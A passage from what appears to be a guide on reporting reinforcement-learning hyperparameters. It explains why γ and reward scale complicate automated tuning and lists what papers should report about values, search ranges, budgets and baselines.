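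The user still has to choose γ, K and the reward scale. Adding γ to the list would require a different measure of success, because the critic's predictions grow with γ and the program would select a higher γ even if the agent did no better. Larger rewards also raise the predictions relative to the bonus for rarely tried values, so the program explores less unless the code normalises the rewards.

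### What to report

For reward scale, γ, K and τ, a paper should give the following details for every method, including the baselines:

- **Value:** the final value on each task, including any library default. Reward scale needs the clipping limits as well, and K needs the number of environments and the minibatch size.
- **Where it is applied:** whether the code scales rewards, advantages or critic targets; whether γ applies per frame or per decision; whether K counts steps or frames and how the code treats time limits; and whether entropy is part of the loss or the reward.
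- **Range searched:** the limits and how the search sampled between them, or a statement that nobody tuned the setting.
- **Budget:** the number of configurations, the seeds and steps for each, and whether the final scores come from new seeds.
- **Baseline:** whether it had the same values, ranges and budget, with a reason for every difference.
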